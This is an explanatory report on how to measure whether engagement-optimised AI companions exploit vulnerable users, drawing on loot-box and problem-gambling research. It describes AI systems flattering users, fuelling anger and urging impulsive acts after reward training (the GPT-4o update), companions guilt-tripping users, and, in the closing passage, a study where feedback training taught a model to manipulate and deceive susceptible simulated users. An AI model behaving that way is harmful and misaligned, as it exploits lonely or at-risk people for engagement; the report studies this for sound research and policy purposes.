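# Measuring when engagement-optimised AI exploits vulnerable users

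## What is being measured, and why gambling is the comparison

A chatbot is a program that converses in ordinary language. Most current chatbots run on a large language model, which generates a reply piece by piece by predicting what text comes next. An *adaptive conversational agent* is a chatbot whose replies change with what it has learned about the user, within one conversation or across many. An *AI companion* is a conversational agent that a company offers, or a person uses, as a friend, partner or confidant. Several companies that make AI companions practise *engagement optimisation*, which means they design or train the product to increase time spent, return visits, messages or payments.

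Holding someone's attention is not harmful in itself. The concern is for *at-risk users*, who are more likely than most to be harmed by the product because of age, illness, isolation, money trouble or a passing crisis. For the purpose of measurement, *exploitation* means gaining engagement or money from a user's vulnerability in a way that leaves the user worse off than another design the company could realistically have shipped. An investigator therefore has to find out what a design gains from vulnerable users and how the same users would have fared under the alternative. Usage data alone cannot establish either. Gambling researchers have worked for decades on a similar problem, in which firms earn money from a legal product that most customers enjoy and some cannot stop using.

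### Who talks to chatbots for company

About half of US adults use chatbots and about a quarter do so daily, according to *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 5,119 people in February 2026. Far fewer use them for emotional support or advice (10%) or companionship (4%), according to a chart from the same survey, Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026). The two groups may overlap, so the figures should not be added. Among adults under 30, one in five get emotional support from chatbots (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026). British figures look higher. In the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, 33% of 2,028 people had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year, though only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. *Large Language Models in the UK*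 (Enock and Margetts) reports 31% for personal and emotional support, but that is a share of regular users, not of the public.

*How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 in autumn 2025. It found that 64% used chatbots, 16% had used them for casual conversation and 12% had used them for emotional support or advice. *Talking to machines* (Herbert, Lister and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,950 children aged 10 to 17 for Australia's online safety regulator and found that 78% had used a general AI assistant and 8% had used an AI companion. *AI Companions* (AI Accountability Lab, 2026), a policy brief from Trinity College Dublin, cites a much higher figure for companions, from a 2025 survey in which 72% of US teenagers had used one.

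Differences in what counts as a companion probably explain much of the gap between 8% and 72%, which is too large to attribute to nationality. Herbert and colleagues sorted products by how companies market them, so they counted a child who confides in ChatGPT as an assistant user. Half of the children who had used assistants had done so for personal or social reasons. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by the Virginia legislature's technology commission, mentions a British survey in which 79% of teenagers had used a "companion" and their favourite was ChatGPT. A study that recruits only from apps marketed as companions will miss most of the relevant behaviour. It may also fail to show who engages in it. Herbert and colleagues found that companion use was more common among children with a disability, especially those with a diagnosed mental health condition, although their sample came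 from an online panel and they relied on children's own reports.

### How a chatbot comes to be optimised for engagement

A company cannot train a language model directly on "time spent", because the figure is available only days later, describes a whole population, and has no formula connecting it to the choice of one word over another. Developers instead use a second model, a *reward model*, to score each candidate reply by how well users are likely to receive it. They then train the chatbot to favour replies that score high.

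*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes an early, simple version of engagement optimisation at Chai Research, which runs a companion app. The researchers trained a reward model on users' behaviour, and the app used it to discard low-scoring replies before users saw them. They tested this with A/B tests, which randomly assign users to different versions of a product. In groups of 10,000 new users, average conversation length rose by up to 70%, and retention, the share of users who come back, rose by more than 30%.

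Meta has published a much fuller account. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, took a social chatbot for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger through 15 versions. Paid annotators compared pairs of replies and picked the more engaging one, and a reward model learned their preferences. Smaller models learned to predict what users would do, for instance whether a user would write again within ten minutes or leave a thumbs-up. The team used these scores to choose replies for the next round of training, trained the chatbot further by reinforcement learning (trial and error against the reward score), and ran a seven-day A/B test on real traffic. They judged each version on two numbers. *Breadth* is the average share of periods in the test week in which a user was active at all. *Depth* is

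$$\text{depth} = \frac{\text{total engagement of all users in the group}}{\text{number of users with any engagement}}$$

and the "lift" is the percentage by which the new version beats the old. Seven of the eight versions that Meta deployed after the public launch raised engagement, the best of them by 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

Both numbers are averages, so they can hide what happens to at-risk users. If ten people send ten messages each, a 20% rise in depth could mean that all ten now send twelve, or that nine carry on as before and the tenth sends thirty. The second case is much more worrying if the tenth person is a lonely fourteen-year-old, but the dashboard shows the same figure for both. Nie and colleagues screened every version for safety violations, but neither engagement measure accounts for the user's wellbeing.

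User ratings introduce their own bias. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained Meta's assistant to earn the heart emoji that users can attach to a reply. Only about 0.1% of messages get one, often in chats where users bond with the AI. The team chose the heart because it correlated with retention. Users who gave hearts at a rate ten percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. Giving hearts the heaviest weight in training raised their rate by 28% in a live test, but scores for helpfulness and safety fell. Users seldom give a heart to a refusal, so the reward model scored refusals lower even when refusing was right. In some runs, the chatbot began closing with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!"

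Such a process can go wrong without anyone intending harm. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that had been trained with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The A/B tests had looked good. According to New York Times reporting reprinted in Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, people were more likely to return daily to the version that won. OpenAI launched it even though some expert testers had found it slightly off, then began withdrawing it within days. A worse possibility is that training could teach a model to single out susceptible users, again without anyone intending it.

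### How the product changes with the user

Adaptation starts within a single conversation. Each time Meta's chatbot replies, its input is the developer's standing instructions, the character's description and the conversation so far. Someone who mentions homework, a divorce or not having slept has changed that input and may get a different answer, whether or not a database records them as a minor or as distressed. *Memory* extends this across conversations by storing details and adding them to later inputs. OpenAI found that memory made flattery worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

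A *persona* is the character the chatbot plays, and users can often write their own. Product features then build on the user's relationship with that character. AI Accountability Lab examined five companion apps. One of them, Replika, keeps a "diary" that steers conversation towards personal topics. Three of the five keep a numerical score of the relationship and unlock features such as more "intimacy" as the score rises.

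### Loot boxes, variable rewards and the PGSI

A *loot box* is a virtual chest or pack in a video game with random contents. Players often buy it with real money. A *direct purchase* is an in-game purchase whose contents the player knows in advance. Suppose a loot box costs £2 and has a 1% chance of holding the item a player wants. On average, a player will need to open 100 boxes to get the item, which costs £200. But about 37% of players (0.99<sup>100</sup>) will not have it after 100 boxes, and about 5% will still not have it after spending £600 on 300 boxes.

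Psychologists call this a variable-ratio schedule, in which the reward comes after an unpredictable number of attempts. Laboratory animals on such a schedule respond quickly and steadily, and they persist long after the rewards stop, because a run of unrewarded attempts looks the same as earlier runs that ended in a reward. Slot machines work on the same principle.

*Problem gambling* is gambling that a person struggles to limit and that damages their life or the lives of those around them. Surveys usually measure it with the Problem Gambling Severity Index (PGSI), which Canadian researchers published in 2001. Respondents answer nine questions about the past twelve months, each from "never" (0) to "almost always" (3), so scores run from 0 to 27. A score of 8 or more counts as problem gambling, and 3 to 7 as moderate risk. Five questions concern money: betting more than one can afford, needing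 larger stakes for the same excitement, going back to win money back, borrowing or selling things to gamble, and causing financial trouble at home. The other four cover guilt, criticism from others, effects on health, and the respondent's sense of having a problem. The PGSI screens for problem gambling but does not diagnose it, and its scores depend on what people will admit. *Harms associated with loot boxes and simulated gambling in video games* (Greer, Murray Boyle and Jenkinson) found reliable evidence that buying loot boxes is associated with problem gambling, but this does not establish which leads to the other.

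### Where the comparison holds, and where it breaks

Commercial gambling draws a large share of its revenue from a small share of its customers, many of whom have high scores on the Problem Gambling Severity Index (PGSI). Companion apps may also depend on heavy users for revenue, but this depends on how they charge. A flat subscription brings in the same amount whether a user sends ten messages or ten thousand, and heavy users cost more to serve. An app that sells individual upgrades or earns from advertising has a clearer financial incentive to increase use.

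Minors have access to both online gambling and AI companions. An online casino can tailor its offers to a customer's betting history, and a companion tailors every sentence to its user. In both cases, the company holds the records that would settle most arguments, while outsiders have to rely on surveys. JCOTS names this information gap as one of the main obstacles to policy. It also links dependence to design features that give intermittent rewards, such as varied replies and daily login streaks, but concedes that there is little evidence yet that such features cause harm across the population.

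The comparison with loot boxes is weaker than it sounds. A company can publish a loot box's odds and a regulator can check them by opening a few thousand boxes, but a chatbot has no fixed odds and requires no stake. Calling the conversation a variable-ratio schedule is a figure of speech until someone defines the "win", which might be a tender reply or a surprising one, and measures when it arrives.

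The harm differs too, since most of what people fear from companions is not financial. Rewording the PGSI for chatbots does not solve this. A user with no money trouble would score zero on five of the nine questions, and would have to average "most of the time" on the other four to reach 8.

Chatbots can also help. In some of the studies JCOTS reviews, loneliness, depression or anxiety fell, though mostly over days or weeks and in small samples. In one, the gains seen at two months had almost disappeared by three. Among the Australian children who had used these tools, 85% had at some point felt something good because of them and 47% had felt something bad. A longer conversation may therefore harm one user and benefit another, and a study that records only harms cannot show which design is better. Two users of the same app also get different products, because their personas and memories differ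 and an A/B test may have given them different models. This makes exposure to an app much harder to define precisely than the number of loot boxes bought.

### The concern and the caution

JCOTS cites the suicides of a 14-year-old boy and a 13-year-old girl who had used Character.AI, a companion app. When the app failed one day in June, AISI found that posts on the app's user forum rose to more than 30 times the hourly average. Many users described anxiety, restlessness or lost sleep during outages. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained use to slightly lower well-being later on. None of this evidence shows how common harm is, because the cases come without a count of similar users who were fine, and the people who post during an outage are the ones who minded most.

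Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for a Washington technology think tank, warns against moral panic. He objects to the "addiction" narrative and to bans and age checks borrowed from social media law, which in his view cut children off from benefits without addressing the risks. He also accepts that recent deaths show a clear need for effective rules, and he wants more research. Surveys give some support to his suspicion that alarm about chatbots can exceed the harm people experience. In a June 2026 Pew survey, 39% of US adults said chatbots do more to hurt people who use them for loneliness, and 19% said they do more to help (*Americans skeptical of AI chatbots for mental health support*, Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026). When the February survey asked Americans about their own happiness and relationships, the most common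 answer was that chatbots neither helped nor hurt. But an average person's answer is poor evidence about the few who are most at risk, and gambling surveys would also look reassuring if judged by average answers.

Establishing whether an AI exploits vulnerable users takes several steps, in order. An investigator first states exactly which users, design, comparison, outcome and period the claim covers, then works out who is at risk and how to identify them. Next, researchers test the agent by sending it conversations that differ only in a sign of vulnerability and comparing the replies. A bad reply does not always cause harm, so they also measure use, dependence and harm in real people. Lonely people may seek out AI companions, so a link between use and loneliness proves little until researchers assign designs at random or find a ban, age limit or product change that comes close to random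 assignment. Company records can also show who spent the time and money, and what staff knew. A regulator or court can then decide whether the harm is significant, as a ban under Article 5 of the EU's AI Act requires.

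## What loot box studies found and what their designs could show

Loot box researchers have spent about eight years studying whether a product that most people enjoy does particular damage to a few, a question chatbot researchers now face. They began with one-off surveys, moved on to panels, which question the same people more than once, and have tried at least one laboratory experiment. The surveys show fairly consistently that people who spend more on loot boxes tend to have more gambling problems, but the reason is much less certain.

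### What the surveys found

Zendle and Cairns (2018), in *Video game loot boxes are linked to problem gambling*, posted links to a survey on Reddit's gaming pages. They kept 7,422 responses from adults, who reported their monthly spending on loot boxes and answered the nine PGSI questions. On average, problem gamblers reported spending between $20 and $40 a month, compared with between $1 and $10 for people who scored zero. But only 104 respondents were problem gamblers. Zendle and Cairns also stated in the invitation that the survey was about loot boxes and gambling, which may have made people with strong feelings about both more likely to take part.

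To deal with this, the same researchers repeated the survey without revealing its purpose in *Loot boxes are again linked to problem gambling* (2019). They recruited Americans on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, with an advertisement that mentioned only spending in games. They also hid the PGSI among questions on impulsiveness and removed 119 people who guessed the subject. Among the remaining 1,172, problem gamblers spent an average of $38.24 on loot boxes in the past month, against $11.14 for people who scored zero on the PGSI. But nearly 18% of the sample were problem gamblers, far more than in the general population.

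Both surveys express the strength of the link as *eta squared* (η²):

$$\eta^2 = \frac{\text{variation between groups}}{\text{total variation}}$$

Both surveys grouped people into four bands by PGSI score, and a person's band accounted for about 5% of the variation in loot box spending (eta squared was 0.054 in the first survey and 0.051 in the second). In the 2019 results, a randomly chosen problem gambler would have spent more than a randomly chosen person with a score of zero about 62% of the time, counting ties as half. With no link, the figure would be 50%. The link is far too weak to tell from someone's spending whether they have a gambling problem, but it is close in strength to the link between problem gambling and alcohol dependence, which clinicians take seriously.

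The link looked stronger in teenagers. *Adolescents and loot boxes* (Zendle, Meyer and Over, 2019) surveyed 1,155 people aged 16 to 18 and found a correlation of 0.347 between loot box spending and gambling problems, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring it gives an eta squared of 0.120, more than double the adult figure. Age may not fully explain the difference, because this survey used a different gambling questionnaire, designed for adolescents. It again recruited through Reddit, but this time from pages about games that contain loot boxes. Almost half of the respondents were 18.

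Two reviews have pooled the early studies. *Meta-analysis of the relationship between problem gambling, excessive gaming and loot box spending* (Garea, Drummond and colleagues, 2021) combined 15 studies and found an average correlation of 0.26, or about 7% of the variation. *Loot boxes, problem gambling and problem video gaming* (2021) reports an average of 0.27, with a positive link in 12 of 13 publications. The two reviews cover much the same studies, so their agreement does little to rule out a flaw that those studies share.

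Many players think of loot boxes as gambling, and most loot box surveys gave the PGSI to everyone without defining the word. A player who had never placed a bet might therefore answer "Have you felt that you might have a problem with gambling?" with loot boxes in mind, so loot box spending would be correlated partly with itself. Xiao, Newall and James (2023), in *To screen, or not to screen*, tested this by splitting 2,027 people into two groups. One group received the PGSI in the usual way. In the other, only people who had recently spent money on gambling received it, along with a list of what counted as gambling and an instruction to leave loot boxes out. Loot box spending and problem gambling were correlated in both groups, so confusion over the word is unlikely to explain the link. But problem gambling scores were inflated in the unscreened group, which casts some doubt on the exact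 figures in earlier surveys.

Sampling matters at least as much. In the Reddit survey of teenagers, 40.5% had paid for a loot box in the past month. *Adolescent Problem Gaming and Loot Box Purchasing in Video Games* (Ide, Nakanishi and colleagues, 2021) used a population-based cohort in Tokyo and found 57 buyers among 1,615 gamers aged 14, or 3.5%. Of those buyers, 40% showed signs of problem gaming, compared with 15% of the other gamers. The Tokyo sample is better, but the study's single question about purchases was whether the child had spent real money on items or rewards in games, which would also cover purchases with no element of chance.

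Not every recent survey finds the link. In *Internet Gaming Disorder, Problem Gambling Symptoms and Mental Health in Spanish Adolescents*, published in June 2026, teenagers who made in-game purchases had 1.74 times the rate of gambling symptoms after adjustment for other factors, but opening loot boxes made no significant difference. The researchers asked only whether a child had opened any. This groups someone who opened one free box with someone who spends €100 a month, so it could easily miss a link that depends on heavy spending.

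### Two directions, and a possible common cause

Even a perfectly measured correlation between loot box spending and problem gambling would have two possible explanations. Under what researchers call the *gateway hypothesis*, buying loot boxes may accustom players to paying for a chance, so that some go on to gamble and develop a problem. Alternatively, people who already have a gambling problem may find loot boxes unusually attractive and spend more on them. A survey that asks about both behaviours on the same day cannot show which came first.

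*Beyond loot boxes* raises the possibility that something else might produce both loot box spending and gambling problems. One candidate is access, since people who can buy loot boxes may also have easy access to online gambling. Another is impulsiveness. In the survey of 16- to 18-year-olds, impulsiveness had almost no relationship with loot box spending (a correlation of 0.061), although it was associated with gambling problems. However, the survey measured it with five yes-or-no questions, which may have been too crude to show whether it explains the link.

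The direction of causation matters for prevention, but perhaps less for judging the company, because a firm can profit from a player's gambling problem without having created it. Zendle and Cairns argued that their findings gave grounds for regulation in either case. Whether profiting in this way is exploitation depends on whether the same players would be better off under another design, which cannot be inferred from the correlation.

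### Direct purchases as a comparison

People with more money, or less control over it, probably spend more on everything in a game. This would link loot box purchases to problem gambling even if the random contents had no effect. Direct purchases can be used to test this because they involve the same games, payment systems and players, but the buyer knows what they will get. If general overspending fully explained the link, problem gambling should be linked about equally to both kinds of purchase.

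The three surveys give these values of eta squared for the link with problem gambling:

| Survey | Loot boxes | Other in-game purchases |
|---|---|---|
| Zendle and Cairns, 2018 | 0.054 | 0.004 |
| Zendle and Cairns, 2019 | 0.051 | 0.025 |
| Zendle and colleagues, ages 16 to 18 | 0.120 | 0.032 |

Loot boxes have the stronger link every time, but the size of the gap varies considerably. In the 2019 data, the researchers ran three tests of whether the two links differed; one found a difference and two did not. The results disagreed partly because of a few very large spenders, with reported loot box spending ranging from nothing to $2,300 in a month.

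*Problem gamblers spend less money when loot boxes are removed* reports that problem gamblers spent less in a game after it dropped loot boxes, which would be surprising if they simply overspent on whatever was for sale. That result also weakened under stricter statistical corrections.

The comparison cannot show the direction of causation. Gamblers may prefer loot boxes to direct purchases because of the element of chance, which would produce the same pattern as loot boxes leading people to gamble. Loot boxes and direct purchases can also differ in ways other than chance. When Zendle and colleagues asked teenagers why they bought loot boxes, the most common reason was an advantage in the game (22%), followed by getting particular items or completing a collection (19%) and the thrill of opening the box (16%). The link with gambling problems was also slightly stronger where the contents were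 available only for a limited time, a sales tactic that works just as well without randomness.

### Following the same people over time

A panel study can show whether loot box spending came before gambling. Researchers start with people who do not gamble, record what they spend on loot boxes, and return months later to see who has started gambling. If the researchers identified the non-gamblers correctly, existing gambling can't explain the earlier purchases.

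Brooks and Clark (2022), in *The gamblers of the future?*, began with 415 non-gamblers and 221 gamblers aged 18 to 26. Non-gamblers who had spent more on loot boxes were more likely to have started gambling six months later, and spent more on it. Spending on direct purchases predicted neither. The study also found early signs that gambling-related beliefs predict loot box spending. Among people who did not use loot boxes at the start, those with distorted beliefs about gambling went on to spend more on them. Both explanations that the surveys left open may therefore be partly right.

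Brooks and Clark also used the Risky Loot Box Index, which they had developed to measure the problems people have with loot boxes rather than how much they spend. Respondents rate their agreement with five statements, such as "Once I open a Loot Box, I often feel compelled to open another". Others concern playing longer than intended or putting off work and chores to get more boxes. High scores also predicted later gambling. The index is useful because spending alone doesn't show whether someone is in difficulty. A person on a low income may be in difficulty at $20 a month, while a richer player can spend $200 without difficulty.

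Children are harder to study, because few of them gamble and even fewer develop a disorder. González-Cabrera, Basterra-González and colleagues (2023), in *Loot box purchases and their relationship with internet gaming disorder*, surveyed pupils aged 11 to 17 at seven schools in the Spanish province of Valencia, and matched 2,213 of them across two waves about six months apart. Pupils who had bought loot boxes by the first wave were 2.28 times as likely as other pupils to report online gambling at the second. This may not mean that loot boxes led them to gamble, because the calculation does not appear to exclude pupils who were gambling at the first wave, when buyers were already 2.87 times as likely to gamble. The gambling question, as the paper words it, covered the previous twelve months, so a pupil could truthfully answer yes at the second wave because of a bet placed before the first.

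The same paper also reports that girls who had bought loot boxes had 10.74 times the risk of online gambling disorder. Only nine girls met the criteria for the disorder at the second wave, and the 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about 2 to 49. González-Cabrera and colleagues urge caution about this result. They did not test whether gambling led to later loot box purchases.

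Palmer, Brooks and Clark (2025), in *A longitudinal replication study testing migration from video game loot boxes*, repeated the adult panel in British Columbia, Canada, but exclusions and dropout left them with a small sample. They recruited mostly through Reddit, and 317 people completed the first survey. Removing those who failed attention checks, lived elsewhere or showed signs of being bots left 126, of whom 83 said they did not currently gamble. Six months later, 54 of the 83 answered again, and seven had started gambling.

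Seven cases are too few for much analysis. In an ordinary test, each doubling of loot box spending was associated with 31% higher odds of starting to gamble, but the result was well short of statistical significance (p = 0.118). The researchers then ran a Bayesian analysis, which combines new data with a *prior*, a statement of which effect sizes were plausible beforehand. They built an *informed prior* from the Brooks and Clark data. The estimate became 27% higher odds per doubling, with an interval from 7% to 50%. The Bayes factor was 7.46, meaning the data were about seven times as likely if there was a link as if there was none, which by convention is moderate evidence.

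Using earlier results in this way is legitimate, and Palmer and colleagues are open about it. But the greater certainty comes largely from the earlier panel, so the analysis should not count as independent confirmation that loot boxes lead people to start gambling. The new data are compatible with the earlier finding but could not have established it alone. The university's account, Centre for Brain Health's *When gaming leads to gambling*, nevertheless quotes Palmer as saying that heavier spenders were "significantly more likely to begin gambling later".

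The evidence on gambling spending was stronger. Loot box spending predicted how much the original non-gamblers later spent on gambling, even in an ordinary test (p = 0.005). Direct purchases also predicted it when considered alone, but not once the model included loot boxes. Some of the seven who "started" gambling may have been returning to it, since 35 of the 83 original non-gamblers had gambled at some point in their lives.

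Dropout limits what the study can show about how many non-gamblers started gambling. Across all 126 participants, those who missed the follow-up had spent a median of $100 on loot boxes in the previous year, against $50 for those who stayed. More than half of the original gamblers dropped out, compared with about a third of the non-gamblers. Of the 54 non-gamblers who stayed, 7 (13%) had started gambling. If none of the 29 who dropped out did, the true rate was 7 in 83, or 8%. If all of them did, it was 36 in 83, or 43%. Neither extreme is likely, but the true rate could be well away from 13%, because heavier spenders were more likely to drop out.

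The newest panel of adolescents has a larger problem of the same kind. Eva Grosemans and colleagues surveyed 2,289 Belgians aged 10 to 17, but only 561 took part in both waves, a year apart. The publisher's summary, *Teens who play video games with gambling-like elements* (2025), reports that using gambling-like elements in games predicted later gambling, but not the reverse. Their cross-lagged model tests both directions at once and accounts for what each person was already doing at the start. The effects were modest. "Gambling-like elements" included prize wheels and gambling videos as well as loot boxes, and the most common form of gambling was scratch cards, so the result provides little evidence about loot boxes in particular or about harmful gambling.

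Hibai López González, a University of Barcelona researcher, commented on the Belgian study in Science Media Centre Spain's *Adolescents who play video games with loot boxes and other gambling-like elements* (2025). He accepted that gaming seemed to come before gambling and called for firm regulation, but he also said that some people may be drawn to both. This could be true even if gaming comes first. A teenager who likes risk might buy loot boxes at 14, because any child with a phone can, and start betting at 17, when it becomes easier.

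Most of the panels found evidence of a gateway. *Scrutinizing the Gateway Relationship Between Gaming and Gambling Disorder*, a review published in January 2025, identified five panels of adolescents that tested for one, and all five found it. Two of the four adult panels also did. However, the exposures varied and included gambling advertisements and betting with virtual items, so the nine panels can't be counted as nine tests of loot boxes.

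### The laboratory experiment

An experiment can rule out a common cause because the researcher decides who gets the loot boxes. D'Amico, Drummond and colleagues (2022), in *No effect of short term exposure to gambling like reward systems*, had 153 adults play a candy-matching game for 20 minutes. One group could buy random power-ups with coins earned in the game, another could choose the same power-ups from a shop, and a third had none. Everyone then did a task that measures risk-taking by how much people pump a virtual balloon, when each pump earns more tokens but may burst the balloon and lose them all.

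The three groups pumped about equally. The data favoured "no increase in risk-taking" over "some increase" by about 9 to 1 for random rewards versus none, and by about 11 to 1 for random rewards versus the shop. This is evidence against an immediate effect, not just a failure to find one. However, the researchers assigned people to groups in alternating order of sign-up, which is weaker than random assignment because whoever enrols participants can predict the next group.

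D'Amico and colleagues list several reasons why a real effect might not have appeared. Twenty minutes is short, and players may not have cared about the rewards. The coins were easy to earn, so spending them was hardly a risk. The team had avoided real money to protect any problem gamblers who took part, but only two people scored in that range, so the study could reveal almost nothing about how the most vulnerable respond. The balloon task may also measure the wrong thing, since scores on it were unrelated to scores on the Risky Loot Box Index. The experiment therefore makes it less likely that loot boxes quickly raise players' general appetite for risk, but it provides little evidence about the effects of paying for boxes over months in a game that the player's friends also play.

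Researchers could also test whether buying loot boxes leads to gambling by persuading some teenagers to stop buying them and seeing whether fewer of them take up gambling. This work is at a very early stage. González-Cabrera, Caba-Machado and colleagues (2026), in *A Wise Intervention for Adolescents Who Purchase Loot Boxes (WISEBOx)*, tried such a programme with 38 buyers and no control group. Fewer participants reported buying loot boxes when asked one month later than had reported it for the whole year before. If the later question covered only that month, some drop would be likely even without the programme. The researchers call for controlled trials.

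### Lessons for chatbot research

Loot box researchers learned most when they could compare loot boxes with direct purchases. Chatbot studies need a similar comparison product, one that differs from the suspect product only in the feature being studied. For a companion app that keeps a relationship score, that would be the same companion without the score. Comparing its users with people who use no chatbot would mix up the effect of the score with the effect of having a companion to talk to. If no version without the score exists, researchers can at least ask about time spent with ordinary assistants. If loneliness is linked equally to time spent with the companion and with ordinary assistants, the companion's special features probably don't explain the link.

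Following people early means enrolling them before they use the product, or within days of starting, and recording how lonely or distressed they are at that point. The study also has to run long enough to observe the behaviour it is measuring. Among the teenagers who bought loot boxes in the survey by Zendle and colleagues, 81% made their first purchase more than a month after starting the game, so a four-week study would have missed most first purchases. Starting in childhood doesn't guarantee that a study will capture exposure to loot boxes either. *Kid gamers to adult gamblers?* followed an Irish cohort and found that online gaming at 17 was associated with more frequent online gambling at 20, but computer gaming at 9 was not. These children were born in 1998 and turned nine before loot boxes were widespread. A chatbot may change more in a year than games did in ten, so researchers will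 need to record which version each person used.

Heavy users will probably be the hardest to keep in a study, and the sample size should allow for it. Suppose that 13% of participants develop the outcome and 65% return for the follow-up, as among the Canadian non-gamblers. To observe 100 cases, researchers would need about 770 real, eligible people at the follow-up and nearly 1,200 at the start. They can also ask at enrolment for permission to collect usage records, so that they still have data on people who stop answering surveys. When data are still missing, they should publish best-case and worst-case estimates alongside the main one.

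Finally, a link to a disorder is a poor substitute for measuring harm. Etchells, Morgan and Quintana (2022), in *Loot box spending is associated with problem gambling but not mental wellbeing*, surveyed 2,728 players and found the familiar link with gambling problems, but none with mental wellbeing. Measuring only one of the two would have made the results look either alarming or reassuring. A chatbot study that reported only that heavy users score higher for depression would be incomplete in the same way. It should also include questions about lost sleep, unaffordable spending and friends no longer seen, and specify whether a chatbot counts as company. Otherwise some users will count the chatbot when responding to "I have no one to talk to" and others won't, which would repeat the confusion over the word "gambling".

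## Stating exploitation as a claim that can be tested

"Exploitation" is a moral judgement as well as a description, so an investigator has to break it into factual claims that evidence could refute. The link between loot box spending and problem gambling, for example, does not settle whether game companies exploit anyone.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) defines exploiting someone as taking unfair advantage of them, using their vulnerability for one's own benefit. Philosophers disagree about what makes an advantage unfair, but a researcher can avoid much of that dispute by comparing the AI's design with a workable alternative. The claim then has four parts: the provider gains, the gain depends on a vulnerability, the user is worse off than under the alternative, and the design causes the difference.

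### What would show each part

The provider's gain can be money, but users' time, return visits and messages also count, since companies design their products to increase them. Billing records and usage logs are the natural evidence of these gains. The provider need not make a profit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone who takes unfair advantage of another person and then runs into unforeseen costs has still exploited that person. By the same reasoning, an app that loses money on its heaviest users could still be exploiting them.

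To show that the gain depends on a vulnerability, researchers need to test whether an engagement-optimised design raises use or spending more among at-risk users than among others, or more in the same person during a crisis than before it. The agent may treat at-risk users differently, or it may treat everyone alike and gain more from some of them. A loot box with the same odds for every player can still take more money from problem gamblers, so an audit that looks only for different treatment will miss some exploitation. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) similarly distinguishes exploiting an individual, which starts with learning how that individual can be exploited, from exploiting a group, which requires only a measurable trait that predicts how its members will behave.

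Whether the user is worse off depends on what his situation is compared with. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a hiker lost in a desert who pays a seller $1,000 for water. The hiker is better off than if the seller had never appeared, but worse off than if the price had been fair. Likewise, a companion app can leave a lonely user better off than he would be with nobody to talk to, and still exploit him if another workable version would have served him better. Such versions often exist already. A company that runs A/B tests has at least two, and OpenAI showed it had an alternative to its flattering GPT-4o update when it withdrew the update.

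The last part, causation, is usually the hardest to establish. Heavy users could be lonelier than light users even if the app made every one of them less lonely.

### Cases that fail the test

Heavy use does not count as exploitation if the user is no worse off for it. Someone who talks to an AI companion for three hours a day may be practising a language or getting through a bereavement.

Persuasion is harder to separate from exploitation. A chatbot that urges someone to buy a subscription for reasons that would apply to anyone is engaging in ordinary salesmanship. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) draws the line at replies that use something the customer has disclosed, such as anxiety or money trouble, as a reason or as pressure to do what the company wants. Franklin and colleagues put more weight on whether the influence is hidden, since people usually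 know when someone is trying to persuade them. But they concede that guilt trips can work openly. For example, a companion chatbot can openly tell a user that it will be lonely if he logs off, and he may stay because he cannot bear to disappoint others.

A design that harms everyone equally may be a worse product than one that exploits a few people, but its harm does not depend on a particular group's vulnerability. However, some weaknesses are nearly universal, such as the tendency to mind losses more than equal gains. A design that profits from one of these could exploit nearly everyone, and a comparison between at-risk users and others would find no difference.

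Harming someone without gaining from it is a different wrong from exploitation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts medical students whose seniors insult them with medical interns who work long hours for low pay. The insults are abuse rather than exploitation because nobody gains from them, whereas hospitals or patients may gain from the interns' cheap labour. If a chatbot gives a frightened user dangerously wrong advice about a medicine and the company gains nothing from it, the company may be negligent, but it has not exploited the user.

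### Whether anyone has to intend it

None of the four parts requires anyone to mean harm. A company can profit from loneliness, at the lonely person's expense and because of its product's design, without any employee knowing. Philosophers disagree about whether this counts as exploitation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether a person can exploit someone by mistake. Steiner (2018), in *Exploitation, Intentionality and Injustice*, argues that exploitation, as a form of injustice, need not be intentional. Researchers can measure the harm to users without settling this question, because the harm is the same size either way.

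Intent matters more for blame and punishment, and it may also matter when a company gains nothing. Suppose a company builds a feature to hook lonely users, but the feature doesn't work. This doesn't meet the four-part test because the company gained nothing, but its intent might still justify calling this attempted exploitation.

Franklin and colleagues adopt a behavioural definition under which an AI system aims at an outcome if it had other actions available, can recognise the outcome, predicts that its action will bring it about, and benefits from it. A chatbot might meet all four conditions even though everyone who built it meant well, so evidence about the chatbot's aims should not be treated as evidence about the company's.

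### A demonstration with simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that training can produce this result without anyone asking for it. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training. In their main targeting experiment, the model played a therapist to simulated users struggling with problems such as drinking, gambling or violence. Each user came with a short profile, like the notes a chatbot's memory might hold, and a message about their situation.

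The researchers made some users "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. Their profiles implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the other users' profiles implied independence. A second copy of the Llama model then played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the therapist on both, and repeated the cycle until its ratings stopped rising.

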